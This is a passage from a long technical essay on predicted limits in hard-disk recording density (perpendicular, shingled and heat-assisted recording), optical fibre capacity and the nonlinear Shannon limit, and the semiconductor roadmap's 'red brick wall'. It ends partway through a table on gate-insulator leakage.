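Perpendicular recording also strengthens the write field. A longitudinal head writes with the field that leaks from the gap between its two poles. A perpendicular disk has an extra layer of easily magnetised material, the soft underlayer, beneath the recording film. The field runs from a narrow pole straight down through the film and into the underlayer, which carries it back to a wider part of the head. This places the film inside the magnetic circuit, where the field is roughly twice as strong as the leaked field. Thompson and Best note that the energy density of a film rises roughly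 with the square of the field needed to reverse its magnetisation, so doubling the write field allows about four times the energy density.

In April 2005 Hitachi demonstrated perpendicular recording at 230 gigabits per square inch, with a 10-nanometre gap between head and disk, according to *Hitachi Demos 230 Gb Per Square Inch Data Density on Perpendicular Recording* (2005). Toshiba's first commercial drive to use the method, released later that year, stored 133 gigabits per square inch.

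### Why it took thirty years

Engineers had known about perpendicular recording for much longer than that. *History of Magnetic Disk Storage Based on Perpendicular Magnetic Recording* (Hoagland, 2003) recounts how IBM based its second disk drive on it from 1955. IBM's engineers saw no clear gain in density, but chose the method because it suited a hard steel disk and a cheap type of head. The heads floated above the disk on a thin cushion of air, but in tests they kept hitting the surface, and the steel was never smooth enough. IBM returned to longitudinal recording in 1960. The project had combined several poorly understood technologies, and for years afterwards IBM allowed only one major change in each generation of drives.

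Shun-ichi Iwasaki and Yoshihisa Nakamura of Tohoku University in Japan took up the idea around 1975. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of PMR Inventor Team* (2016), Nakamura recalls calculating that the border between longitudinal bits would never shrink to zero, however close the head came. His group then found that a soft layer under a cobalt-chromium film made recording about ten times as sensitive. Companies tried to make flexible disks this way, partly because the group's early heads needed a part on each side of the medium. But the stiff metal film made the plastic curl, and dust damaged the heads. Many companies had given up by the end of the 1980s, and the group switched to hard disks in 1989.

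Thompson and Best judged in 2000 that longitudinal and perpendicular recording were about equal at the densities of the time. They wrote that switching to perpendicular recording "would cause a fatal delay in development" for any company that tried it, because the density of longitudinal recording was doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a company that spent three years on the switch would have found that its rivals had quadrupled their density. Thompson and Best thought perpendicular recording could raise density by a factor of four at most, which would only have let the company draw level.

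The race was not the only obstacle, because perpendicular drives also had serious technical problems. Engineers from Toshiba, the disk maker Showa Denko and the head maker TDK describe them in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of PMR Head and Media* (2016):

- The soft underlayer broke up into magnetic regions whose borders produced spikes of noise. Disk makers solved this by splitting the underlayer in two and coupling the halves through ruthenium, as they had done with longitudinal films.
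- In longitudinal films, chromium had collected between the grains and separated them. It did not do this well in perpendicular films, so Toshiba used an oxide instead.
- Some of the new grains were much harder to reverse than others. Showa Denko added a continuous magnetic layer on top, which evened out the differences.
- The write pole sometimes erased data when it was supposed to be off. TDK had to adjust the pole's material and the mechanical stress on it, while Showa Denko adjusted the disk.

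The three companies began working together in 2000 and had a prototype in 2001, but did not produce a commercial drive until 2005. Density that doubles every 18 months rises tenfold in five years, which helps to explain why few companies would pay for such a project while longitudinal drives were still improving at that rate. By 2005 Hitachi expected longitudinal recording to reach its practical limit within two product generations, so companies had little to gain by staying with it to avoid the delay.

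### Where perpendicular recording stopped

Fujitsu's engineers forecast in 2006 that conventional perpendicular recording could "never reach 1 Tbit/in²", because no head could produce a write field above 1.7 tesla. Drives reached that density in 2014. But by 2023 perpendicular recording on its own had nearly reached its limit at about 1.2 terabits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*. The forecast was too low by only about a fifth.

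Disks with more complicated layers probably provided part of the extra density. Richter and colleagues analysed a grain made of two loosely coupled halves, a hard one with a high K and a soft one with none. The write field turns the soft half first, which helps to turn the hard half. Depending on the strength of the coupling, the grain reverses in a field 1.4 to 2.6 times weaker than an ordinary grain with the same total K energy needs. Showa Denko's disks use a related arrangement, with thin non-magnetic layers between the magnetic ones to make writing easier. By 2016 its disks had at least 18 layers.

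Shingled recording gets a stronger write field by using a wider pole, which also writes a wider track. To fit more tracks on the disk, the head writes each one over the edge of the one before, like shingles on a roof, and leaves a strip just wide enough to read. The tracks can then be narrower than the pole. But changing one strip damages its neighbour, so the drive has to rewrite a whole group of tracks, and the computer has to organise its data accordingly. Shingling adds a modest 10 per cent to the capacity of Seagate's newest drives.

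### Writing with heat

Iron-platinum has a K about ten times that of the cobalt alloys in ordinary disks. Its grains can therefore have a tenth of the volume and be just as stable, but at room temperature no head can write to them. HAMR gets round this because a magnetic material weakens as it warms and loses its strong magnetism at its Curie temperature. For iron-platinum this is 750 kelvin, or 477 °C. Richter and colleagues approximate the field needed to reverse a grain as:

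Field = 14 tesla × √(1 − (T/750)^2.5)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin. The field falls slowly at first and then very steeply:

| Temperature | Field needed to reverse a grain |
|---|---|
| 27 °C | 13.3 tesla |
| 327 °C | 9.2 tesla |
| 427 °C | 5.6 tesla |
| 471 °C | 2.0 tesla |
| 477 °C | 0 |

A head that produces 2 tesla can write only when the grains are within a few degrees of their Curie temperature. The spot being written heats and cools in less than a nanosecond, and as it cools, the grains' magnetization locks in the direction of the head's field.

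The heated spot must also be only a few tens of nanometres across. A lens can't focus a laser beam that tightly because the light spreads too much, as it does in a lithography machine. HAMR heads therefore carry a tiny metal antenna, called a near-field transducer, just above the disk. Laser light makes the electrons in the antenna oscillate, and their field heats an area much smaller than the light's wavelength.

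The edge of the hot spot largely determines how sharp a bit's border is. Hernandez, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Geometrical Scaling Limits of Heat-Assisted Magnetic Recording*, simulated films with grains of 5 and 7.5 nanometres. Both films gave about the same signal quality when the temperature changed by the same amount across one grain. Smaller grains therefore help only if engineers also make the temperature fall more steeply at the edge of the spot.

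Recording with heat was hard to do reliably. Engineers at the American company RCA had filed a patent on it in 1954, and Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s. Seagate showed a prototype in 2012, but customers did not receive samples to test until 2022. The antenna was a major obstacle. Scheunert, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Grazing-incidence optical magnetic recording with super-resolution*, called it "inherently fragile" and reported that the industry's designs still did not last long enough. Volume shipments began around the end of 2024, judging by Trantham's statement in March 2026 that they had been running for more than 15 months.

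### Disk densities in 2026

In March 2026 Seagate (2026) announced that it was producing HAMR drives of up to 44 terabytes for two large cloud companies. The drives reach that capacity with shingled tracks, which raise each disk's capacity from 4 terabytes to 4.4. In July, Shilov (2026) reported in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* that most of Seagate's drives were sold out through 2028.

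Seagate was the only company mass-producing HAMR drives in March, according to heise online, although all three manufacturers consider the technology necessary for larger drives. Western Digital had fitted eleven disks into a drive and Toshiba had shown a design with twelve. Extra disks don't add much capacity, since going from ten disks to twelve at 2.4 terabytes per disk adds less than 5 terabytes. Toshiba's engineers have also studied using microwaves instead of heat to make grains easier to reverse.

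Manufacturers now usually give capacity per disk instead of areal density. SNIA's *AI Driven Mass-Storage Evolution* (2025), a set of Seagate slides, describes a 24-terabyte drive with 2.4 terabytes on each disk. If that drive is close to the perpendicular limit of 1.2 terabits per square inch, each terabyte per disk corresponds to about 0.5 terabits per square inch. Scaling from Seagate's 2013 disks gives 2.5 terabits per square inch for the current drives instead of 2.0, but manufacturers have since made the disks slightly larger. The table uses the lower conversion.

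| Disk | Terabytes per disk | Terabits per square inch | Multiple of the 1997 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, 2023 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 33 |
| Seagate HAMR, 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 56 |
| Seagate HAMR, shingled, 2026 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 61 |
| Seagate laboratory result, 2025 | 6.5 | about 3.3 | 90 |
| Seagate target for 2032 | 10 | about 5 | 139 |

In its slides, Seagate allows about five years between a laboratory result and a product. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues reported a laboratory record of 2.45 terabits per square inch, a little above the density of the disks Seagate sells now, so this rule has roughly held. By this rule, Seagate needs to demonstrate 10 terabytes per disk by about 2027 to meet its target for 2032.

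### The slowdown

Density kept rising after each predicted limit, but at a very different pace. The table gives average growth rates, nearly all calculated from the densities at the start and end of each period. The rate for the 1990s comes from Thompson and Best.

| Period | Change in density per square inch | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to mid-1980s | 2 kilobits to 20 megabits | 36% |
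| 1991 to 2000 | to 10 gigabits | 60% |
| 2000 to 2005 | 10 to 133 gigabits | 68% |
| 2005 to 2014 | 133 gigabits to 1 terabit | 25% |
| 2014 to 2023 | 1 to 1.2 terabits | 2% |
| 2023 to 2026 | 1.2 to 2.0 terabits | 19% |

Fujitsu gives a growth rate of 100 per cent a year for the 1990s, which is probably more accurate for the end of the decade than for the whole of it. When drives stored about 100 gigabits per square inch, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* called the doubling of processor speed every 18 months "a snail's pace" by comparison. According to the Computer History Museum, growth slowed to single digits from about 2010. Over the next decade, drives gained capacity mainly because manufacturers filled them with helium instead of air, which allowed more disks in each drive.

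The figures for 2023 to 2026 suggest that HAMR has revived growth, though they cover only three years and compare Seagate's best drives with the last perpendicular-recording drives. Seagate's targets of 5 terabytes per disk by 2028 and 10 in 2032 imply growth of 16 to 17 per cent a year, less than half the average for the first thirty years of hard disks.

Some slowdown was unavoidable. If density had grown by 60 per cent a year since 2000, it would now be about 2,000 terabits per square inch. Each bit would cover a third of a square nanometre, which is room for only a few atoms.

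### The ceilings now predicted

The industry's roadmap puts the limit for HAMR at about 4 to 5 terabits per square inch, according to Hernandez and colleagues, so Seagate's target for 2032 is at the top of the expected range. The researchers also simulated a drive at 6 terabits per square inch and found the requirements for its head and disk extremely demanding. Meeting them would probably take "significant invention" in the design of heads and drives.

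Trantham, who works for Seagate, lists several obstacles to higher density. Very small grains lose some of their magnetisation and magnetic anisotropy (K), and their Curie temperatures vary more from one grain to the next. The head has to fly still closer to the disk, which requires a smoother surface and a thinner lubricant. The sensor that reads the data also has to shrink, which makes it noisier and harder to print. The number of grains per bit can't fall much further either, because a bit of 21 by 10 nanometres has room for only about eight grains 5 nanometres wide.

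Patterned disks would go further by storing each bit in a single grain at a fixed position. Density would then depend on how many grains heat leaves pointing the wrong way during writing. In the best case, according to Richter and colleagues, their share is:

Share of grains written wrongly = 1 / (1 + e^(2R))

R is the energy with which the write field pulls on the grain, divided by the thermal energy kT. HAMR lowers it in three ways:

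1. In an ordinary disk with a stability ratio of 60, R is 120, so errors of this type almost never happen.
2. Cold iron-platinum needs a field of up to 14 tesla, seven times what the head can produce. Its high K allows a grain with a seventh of the volume, but the field then pulls on the grain with only a seventh of the energy.
3. Near the Curie temperature the grain's magnetisation is about seven times weaker, which divides R by seven again.
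4. The absolute temperature is about 2.5 times higher than in storage, so R falls to 120 / (7 × 7 × 2.5), or about 1.

The formula then gives an error in about one grain in eight. To reduce this to one in a hundred with the same head and material, engineers would need larger grains, with a stability ratio of 171 at room temperature. Such grains could hold data far longer than any drive needs to, so write errors would limit density before the loss of stored data did.

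About 31 trillion of these grains would fit on a square inch without gaps. If gaps take up half the surface, the capacity is about 15 terabits. Richter and colleagues reach their upper estimate of 20 terabits by assuming a somewhat better alloy or an additional way to make writing easier. They think the grains could realistically cover between a quarter and a half of the surface. At a quarter, the maximum falls from 20 to 10 terabits.

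The error formula follows from the physics of heat, so it would apply to any magnetic grain. But the 20-terabit figure is a method limit, because it also depends on a 2-tesla head, a material similar to iron-platinum and one bit per grain. Seagate and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science are studying disks that record three or more magnetic states in the same place. Four states would store two bits in each place, but researchers still have to work out how to grow the layers, write to them and read them back.

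## The optical fibre capacity crunch

A stronger signal overcomes random noise in an optical fibre, but only up to a point, because intense light disturbs other light in the same fibre. In 2009 researchers began to warn that this effect would cause a "capacity crunch", in which internet traffic would outgrow what a fibre can carry.

### How fibre capacity grew

A fibre is a thin strand of glass with a core that guides light from a laser. Engineers measure the light it loses in decibels, and every 10 decibels of loss cuts the light to a tenth. In 1970, researchers at the glass maker Corning got the loss below 20 decibels per kilometre, so about 1 per cent of the light remained after a kilometre (Richardson, 2016, *New optical fibres for high-capacity optical communications*). Within a decade the loss had fallen to about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so about 1 per cent remained after 100 kilometres.

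Long links at first needed relay stations that turned the light into an electrical signal and back. In the 1990s operators began to replace these stations with optical amplifiers, stretches of fibre containing erbium, which strengthen the light directly. One amplifier strengthens every wavelength in a band about 5 terahertz wide, so operators could send many channels through the same fibre, each on its own wavelength.

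Most of these systems switched the light on and off, which conveys one bit per symbol (a symbol is one state of the light wave). Coherent detection, which reached the market around 2010, allows more bits per symbol. The receiver combines the incoming light with light from its own laser to measure the wave's height and phase. It does this separately for the light's two polarisations, the perpendicular directions in which the wave can vibrate. If the transmitter uses 16 combinations of height and phase, each symbol carries 4 bits in each polarisation. Ellis's *Current Capacity Limits and Activities within the EU Project MODE-GAP* reports that by 2012 several suppliers were selling coherent equipment that sent 100 gigabits per second.

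### Shannon's formula

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that there is a maximum to the bits per second that each hertz can carry:

Bits per second per hertz = log₂(1 + SNR)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the signal power divided by the noise power. The formula applies to each polarisation. A channel can carry about one symbol per second for every hertz of bandwidth, so the result is also the maximum number of bits per symbol. An SNR of 31 allows 5 bits per symbol, 63 allows 6, and 1,023 allows 10.

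Each extra bit per symbol doubles the number of states that the receiver has to tell apart. Engineers draw the states as points on a flat map, where a point's distance from the centre is the height of the wave and its direction is the phase. Twice as many points need twice the area to stay far enough apart that noise does not turn one into another. The power of a wave is proportional to the square of its height, so doubling the area takes double the power. Doubling the SNR therefore adds only one more bit per symbol in each polarisation.

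### Why more light can carry less data

The noise comes mainly from the amplifiers, each of which adds some random light of its own. If that were the only problem, operators could keep raising the SNR by turning up the lasers. But glass slows intense light slightly more than faint light, which physicists call the Kerr effect, so the fluctuations in each channel disturb the phase of the others. Three light waves take part in each such interaction. The height of the interfering wave therefore grows with the cube of the original waves' height, and its power with the cube of their power:

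SNR = P / (N + ηP³)

P is the signal power, N is the amplifier noise, and η measures how strongly the fibre turns light into interference. At low power N dominates, and the SNR rises with P. At high power the interference dominates, and the SNR falls as 1/(ηP²). Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak between them:

N + ηP³ = 3ηP³

P³ = N / 2η

At the best power, the interference is half as strong as the amplifier noise. The table shows the effect of lower and higher powers on a link with a best SNR of 31.

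| Power, relative to the best | SNR | Bits per symbol in each polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| One half | 22 | 4.5 |
| Best | 31 | 5.0 |
| Double | 19 | 4.3 |
| Four times | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The resulting maximum is known as the nonlinear Shannon limit. Ellis put it at about 5 bits per symbol in each polarisation for a 2,000-kilometre link. With two polarisations and the 5 terahertz of the standard erbium band, that makes 50 terabits per second. Richardson assumed 10 terahertz and 5 to 10 bits, which gave 100 to 200 terabits per second. He thought practical and economic constraints would keep commercial systems to around 50.

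Better components don't raise the limit much, because capacity grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Halving the amplifier noise, for example, multiplies the best SNR by about 1.6, which adds 0.7 bits.

### The forecasts

Andrew Chraplyvy of Bell Labs named the problem in a talk in Vienna, *The coming capacity crunch* (2009). Capacity per fibre had been growing a hundredfold every ten years and had reached 32 terabits per second in the laboratory. He warned that an "end" to this growth could be near. Richardson adopted the term in *Science* in 2010. In *Fibre optic cables' data capacity may soon be reached*, Archean relayed Richardson's warning that, without radical innovation, a crunch could severely constrain the internet's growth.

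Forecasters estimated the date of the crunch by extrapolating demand. Antona's 2009 slides, *Key technologies for present and future optical networks*, showed traffic growing by 60 per cent a year. In 2012 Ellis used 40 per cent, which multiplies traffic by 29 in ten years. At that rate, an operator that was adding a handful of 100-gigabit channels at a time would be adding full fibres by about 2022, and would need new cables soon afterwards. In 2016 Ellis told Fibre Systems that if demand kept doubling every two years, operators would reach the limit of current products in two years and the theoretical limit in about ten, which would be about 2026.

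Ellis also helped organise a Royal Society discussion meeting on the subject in London in 2015. Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues summarised its conclusions in *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* (2016). They called the existence of a crunch "certain" but its timing "a matter for speculation". They used "crunch" to mean a restricted supply of capacity, and didn't expect networks to collapse. They also described related shortages, including those of energy and of radio spectrum for mobile phones. They saw little sign that demand was levelling off, and concluded that space-division multiplexing, which sends data down several parallel paths, appeared to be "the only remaining solution".

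Operators seemed less worried than researchers. Gazettabyte's *SDM and MIMO*, an interview with two Bell Labs researchers, asked why the world's leading telecoms companies weren't talking about a crunch if one was coming. Fibre Systems gave part of the answer, noting that running out of capacity on a fibre was not a catastrophe because an operator can install another.

### A limit that depends on the receiver

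Most of the interference between channels isn't random, although the formula treats it as random noise. Glass distorts light according to a known equation, so a receiver with access to every signal in the fibre could in principle calculate and remove the interference. *The nonlinear Shannon limit and the need for new fibres* (Ellis, 2012) cites work showing that capacity would then keep rising with power.

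Real receivers can't calculate all the interference between channels, and the part they can't calculate acts as noise. They lack the processing power to decode all the channels together, and some of the signals that caused the interference never reach them, because channels often join or leave a fibre at junctions along the route. The limit is therefore an estimate for a particular kind of receiver and network. Ellis and colleagues describe it as "only a lower bound" on capacity, so a fibre can carry at least that much and might carry more.

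It is uncertain how far capacity can rise beyond the nonlinear Shannon limit. The signals also interact with the amplifiers' random noise, which receivers cannot predict, and small random changes in polarisation along the fibre make the calculation less accurate. Light of a few tens of watts also destroys a typical telecoms fibre. Ellis estimated that better amplifiers and signal formats might raise the number of bits per hertz by 25 to 100 per cent. Devices that clean up the light along the route might double or triple it, but they would have to handle many wavelengths and complicated signals at once. The nonlinear Shannon limit is a method limit, as the dissenters say, but the known ways around it offer much less than the hundredfold growth per decade that the industry was used to.

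### Wider wavelength bands

The figures of 50 and 200 terabits per second were both for fibres carrying only the wavelengths that erbium amplifiers can strengthen. The glass transmits light well across a range of about 50 terahertz, most of which was unused. Richardson wrote that amplifiers containing bismuth might make the rest usable, but that results were hard to repeat and nobody yet knew whether engineers could build practical ones.

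Ten years later they work well enough for record experiments. In March 2026 Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and its partners reported sending 450 terabits per second between University College London and a data centre in Docklands (NICT, *World Record*, 2026). They used 1,273 wavelengths spread over 42.4 terahertz, with bismuth, thulium and erbium amplifiers. The 39 kilometres of fibre were already in the ground, with splices and repairs that make installed fibre lose more light than fibre on a laboratory reel. The data rate is an estimate that assumes ideal error correction, and the team processed the received signals afterwards instead of in real time.

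The 450 terabits per second is more than twice Richardson's upper figure for a whole fibre, but the gain came from using more bandwidth. Dividing it by 42.4 terahertz and two polarisations gives 5.3 bits per symbol, at the low end of Richardson's range. The short link also had much less noise and interference than a 2,000-kilometre one would, so the experiment did not test the nonlinear limit.

Commercial systems used about 5 terahertz of bandwidth in 2016, when Richardson saw little interest among operators in using more. They now use up to about 10, according to NICT. A fourfold increase beyond that has been achieved only experimentally, and it leaves little room for further increases because it already uses most of the 50 terahertz available in glass.

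### More fibres, cores and modes

The simplest form of space-division multiplexing, and the one operators use, is to add more ordinary fibres. Manufacturers were making more than 200 million kilometres of standard fibre a year by 2016, so it is cheap and proven. Ellis and colleagues expected that the busiest parts of the network would be at least as likely to use parallel standard fibres as any new type of fibre.

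Multicore fibre has several light-guiding cores inside one strand, an idea that dates from 1979. The main difficulty is that light leaks between closely spaced cores and causes interference. In 2025 NICT and Sumitomo Electric sent 1.02 petabits (1,020 terabits) per second over 1,808 kilometres, according to NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025). Their fibre had 19 cores and the same outer diameter as a standard one. Each core carried about 54 terabits per second, almost exactly what Ellis had calculated in 2012 for an ordinary fibre over a similar distance, although the experiment used more than one wavelength band.

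In October 2026, a Chinese team reached 3.2 petabits per second over 10.3 kilometres of 24-core fibre, with signals running in both directions. Zhou (2026), in *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录*, reports that the team used commercial transceiver modules and decoded the signals in real time. The result is about 32 times the ceiling that one of the team's engineers gave for commercial single-core fibre, about 100 terabits per second. The 24 cores account for a factor of 24, and a third wavelength band accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

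Multimode fibre has a single wider core in which light can travel in several patterns, called modes, each carrying its own data. The modes mix on the way, and the receiver has to separate them by calculation, which takes power. Bell Labs gave an early demonstration of this separation in real time. Some standard long-distance fibres carry a single mode at their usual wavelengths but several at shorter ones. NICT's *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) reports an experiment that used multiple modes only at the shorter wavelengths, which tripled the capacity of part of the spectrum.

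### Hollow-core fibre

Hollow-core fibre guides light through air inside a structure of very thin glass walls. It is the only one of these solutions that changes the quantities in the formula. Light travels faster in air than in glass, so signals arrive about 30 per cent sooner. Air also produces far less interference. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) puts the fibre's nonlinear coefficient, which measures the strength of the Kerr effect, at about a thousandth of the value for glass.

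For years the obstacle was loss. Richardson's best examples in 2016 lost about ten times as much light as theory predicted for them, and far more than ordinary fibre. In September 2025 a team backed by Microsoft reported a loss of 0.091 decibels per kilometre in a newer design of fibre, which has nested glass tubes around the core. The best solid glass fibre loses about 0.14, a figure that has hardly improved since the 1980s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss*. Over 100 kilometres, 12 per cent of the light survives in the hollow fibre and 4 per cent in the best solid glass.

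The interference factor η depends on the square of the nonlinear coefficient, so a coefficient a thousand times smaller makes η a million times smaller. With the same amplifier noise, the formula for the best power then gives a power 100 times higher, and the best SNR also rises 100 times. But the higher SNR adds only 6.6 bits per symbol in each polarisation, so a link that carried 5 bits would carry between 11 and 12. Richardson, who also allowed for lower loss, calculated that bits per hertz would increase three- to fourfold at most.

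Current equipment can't use all of that. Sohanpal (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission*, finds that noise in the transmitters and receivers, which hardly mattered in glass, now sets the limit. The hollow-core records are accordingly more impressive for distance than for data rate:

- Udinmwen (2026), in *China just sent 51.3 Tb/s through hollow fiber without boosters*, reports a trial by the fibre maker YOFC over 128 miles (206 kilometres).
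- In another Chinese experiment, 64 terabits per second travelled 626 miles, counting both directions, according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles*.
- *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) cites a transoceanic experiment at 21.7 terabits per second with 266 kilometres between amplifiers. In land networks the usual spacing is about 80.

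Sohanpal also lists a two-way experiment at more than 400 terabits per second, short of the 450 that NICT's team sent through old fibre under London.

Hollow-core fibre has begun to enter service on short routes where delay matters. The Hong Kong operator HKT has a link between data centres that carries 3.2 terabits per second, a small fraction of what ordinary fibre can carry. In London, Colt has connected two sites in its live network, but only as a proof of concept, according to Telecompaper's *Colt, partners complete HCF proof of concept on London network*. Forecasts of wider use differ. Warwick (2026), in *UK university lab hails ‘first major development in optical fibre technology’*, reports that hollow-core fibre is expected to play a dominant role within five years. Analysts at CRU Group think adoption at scale is years away because of cost and limited production, according to Kendall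 (2026), in *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*. The slower forecast seems more likely, given how long EUV and HAMR took to go from a working prototype to volume production.

### What became of the crunch

The table divides the recent records by the number of cores.

| Experiment | Terabits per second | Distance | Terabits per second per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed glass fibre, 42.4 THz (2026) | 450 | 39 km | 450 |
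| 19-core glass fibre (2025) | 1,020 | 1,808 km | 54 |
| 24-core glass fibre, two-way (2026) | 3,200 | 10 km | 133 |
| Hollow-core fibre, two-way (2026) | 64 | about 1,000 km | 64 |

The nonlinear Shannon limit on a single light path in glass has largely held. Engineers have widened the band and added more paths, but none of these experiments shows a long glass link carrying many more bits per hertz than the limit allows. On this point the forecasters of 2009 did better than those who predicted the end of optical lithography, who used an equally sound formula with inputs that soon changed.

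Their dates were less accurate. Ellis's ten years from 2016 have now passed, yet Zhou still describes ordinary fibre systems as gradually approaching their limit. Parallel fibres are one reason for the delay. Demand has probably also grown more slowly than forecasters assumed, although the evidence is thin. Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* gives 30 per cent a year as the common industry view of traffic growth. From 2009 to 2026, growth of 60 per cent a year would multiply traffic by about 3,000, growth of 40 per cent by about 300 and growth of 30 per cent by less than 90.

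### Cost per bit

Polina Bayvel leads optical networks research at University College London. Within weeks of Chraplyvy's talk, she asked in Gazettabyte's *ECOC 2009* (2009) whether the industry faced a capacity crunch or "a cost crunch", and who would pay for it.

Until then, operators had mostly raised capacity by replacing the equipment at the ends of a fibre, which spread the cost of the cable and amplifiers over more data. Suppose a line's cable and amplifiers cost £10 million, its end equipment costs £2 million, and it carries 1 terabit per second. If new end equipment for another £2 million raises the capacity to 10 terabits per second, the total cost per terabit falls from £12 million to £1.4 million. Once the fibre is full, each further 10 terabits needs another line with its own end equipment, so every added terabit costs £1.2 million. Richardson described this as adding capacity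 "at an essentially fixed cost per added bit".

Parallel paths can carry more data with the same total light. In the earlier example, a fibre at half its best power carries 4.5 bits per symbol instead of 5, so two fibres sharing the light of one carry 9 bits, or 80 per cent more data. But amplifying the light accounts for only a small part of the energy used. Ellis estimated in 2012 that the transceivers for a 10-terabit link would use more than 10 kilowatts, compared with 0.1 to 1 kilowatt for all the amplifiers along 2,000 kilometres. A second fibre needs as many transceivers per terabit as the first. If traffic grows exponentially and the energy per bit stays the same, energy use grows exponentially too.

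To bring the cost down again, engineers have to share or shrink the parts that each path would otherwise duplicate. Ellis and colleagues proposed putting several transmitters and receivers on one chip and building amplifiers that each serve many cores. Hollow-core fibre could also help. Tornatore (2026), in *When Less is More*, calculates that combining it with stronger amplifiers could cut a national network's power per terabit by up to 60 per cent. Hollow-core fibre also scatters so little light backwards that one strand can carry traffic both ways. Tornatore estimates that converting 40 to 60 per cent of a network's links to two-way hollow-core fibre would let the network carry up to 70 per cent more traffic and use up to 28 per cent less power per terabit.

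The transceivers depend on signal-processing chips, which became cheaper and more efficient as transistors shrank. Brian Smith of the component maker Lumentum told Gazettabyte that Moore's law is slowing just as fibres approach Shannon's limit, and that the industry will have to change how it adds capacity.

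## The semiconductor roadmap's red brick walls and the research organised against them

The chip industry's shared 15-year plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), also listed the obstacles that might stop transistors from shrinking. Its tables had a red cell wherever nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required, and engineers called the red areas the "red brick wall".

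### How the roadmap worked

The roadmap grew out of American worries about Japanese competition. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel (2004) trace it to workshops in 1987 that planned the work of SEMATECH, the research consortium of American chipmakers. In 1991 another workshop, backed by the US government, proposed reaching features of 0.12 microns by 2000, about one generation early. The industry thought this was possible but doubted it would pay. In November 1992 Gordon Moore chaired a meeting in Texas where about 200 people set out what the next five generations of chips would need. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998.

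By 2001 the work involved 839 experts, more than half of them from chipmakers, according to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001). Each row of their tables covered a quantity, such as the length of a transistor's gate, and each column covered a year. The columns ran annually from 2001 to 2007 and then jumped to 2010, 2013 and 2016. A cell gave the value that the most advanced chips would need in that year, when one company was shipping 10,000 a month and a second was about to follow. The colours showed how close the industry was to meeting it:

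- White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it.
- Yellow meant that they knew of a solution but could not yet use it in production.
- Red meant that nobody knew of a solution that would work in a factory.

The targets mainly reflected what the industry wanted to sell. A central committee extended past trends, including a 29 per cent annual fall in the cost of a transistor, and gave the resulting targets to specialist groups. It did so partly because specialists who set their own targets tended to be cautious. In 1994 many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years, but they could not agree on how it would slow, so the committee assumed it would continue.

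The time horizon also suggested who should do the research. According to Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, companies were expected to pay for research on the next two generations themselves. The two after that needed joint research, and the fifth depended mostly on universities and public laboratories. But the roadmap made nobody responsible for meeting its targets, and it listed possible solutions only as examples so that researchers would keep looking for others.

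### The 100-nanometre wall

The 1999 edition warned of a "100 nm wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition brought that date forward to 2003.

The date moved because chipmakers had been introducing new generations every two years instead of the planned three. They would therefore need half-pitches of 100 nanometres before 2007, the date given in the 1994 roadmap. The industry was approaching the same obstacle more quickly, although the dates alone could have suggested that the technology was in more trouble than before.

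Chipmakers got past the predicted limit without pausing. Irei dates "90-nanometre" processors to May 2004 and "65-nanometre" ones to January 2006, although these names were already becoming unreliable as measures of half-pitch.

Red cells were also weaker forecasts than the word "wall" suggests. The 2001 edition divided them into two groups. The first held values that the experts expected the industry to reach, perhaps late, although they had little confidence in any method proposed so far. The second held values that they thought the industry would never reach, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. The tables used the same red for both groups, so readers could not tell which cells predicted an end to progress. The editors also warned that some readers made the opposite mistake and treated every number as certain to happen, whatever its colour.

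### Gate leakage

The gate insulator is an example of a red cell that chipmakers managed to fill. A transistor has two contacts, the source and the drain, joined by a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate lies above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator. In one common type, a positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons into the channel, which lets current flow between the contacts.

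The gate's hold on the channel depends on its capacitance, the charge it attracts per volt. For each unit of area:

Capacitance = k × ε₀ / d

Here d is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ is a physical constant, and k is the insulator's dielectric constant, about 3.9 for silicon dioxide. In a shorter channel, the drain's electric field reaches further towards the source and can let current through when the transistor should be off. Engineers had kept the gate in control of the current by thinning the silicon dioxide as they shortened the channel.

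By 2001 this layer was less than 2 nanometres thick, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling. An electron behaves like a wave that extends into the insulator and fades with depth. If the insulator is thin enough, some of the wave remains on the far side, so the electron may get through. For silicon dioxide, the leakage is roughly proportional to e^(−12d), where d is the thickness in nanometres. Thinning the layer by 0.2 nanometres therefore multiplies the leakage by about 11, and thinning it from 2.0 to 1.2 nanometres multiplies it by about 15,000.

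Robert Doering of Texas Instruments told a National Academies symposium that nothing can prevent tunnelling through an extremely thin layer of any insulator. Intel had already built an experimental transistor with an oxide layer so thin (0.8 nanometres, less than three atomic layers) that it had lost most of its insulating ability.

The roadmap nevertheless required the insulator to get thinner. *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology* (Arden, 2003) gives the targets for two kinds of chip. Low-standby chips are for devices such as phones that must save battery power when idle.

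| Chip | Year | Equivalent oxide thickness | Leakage allowed per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | 2001 | 1.3–1.6 nm | 15 amperes |
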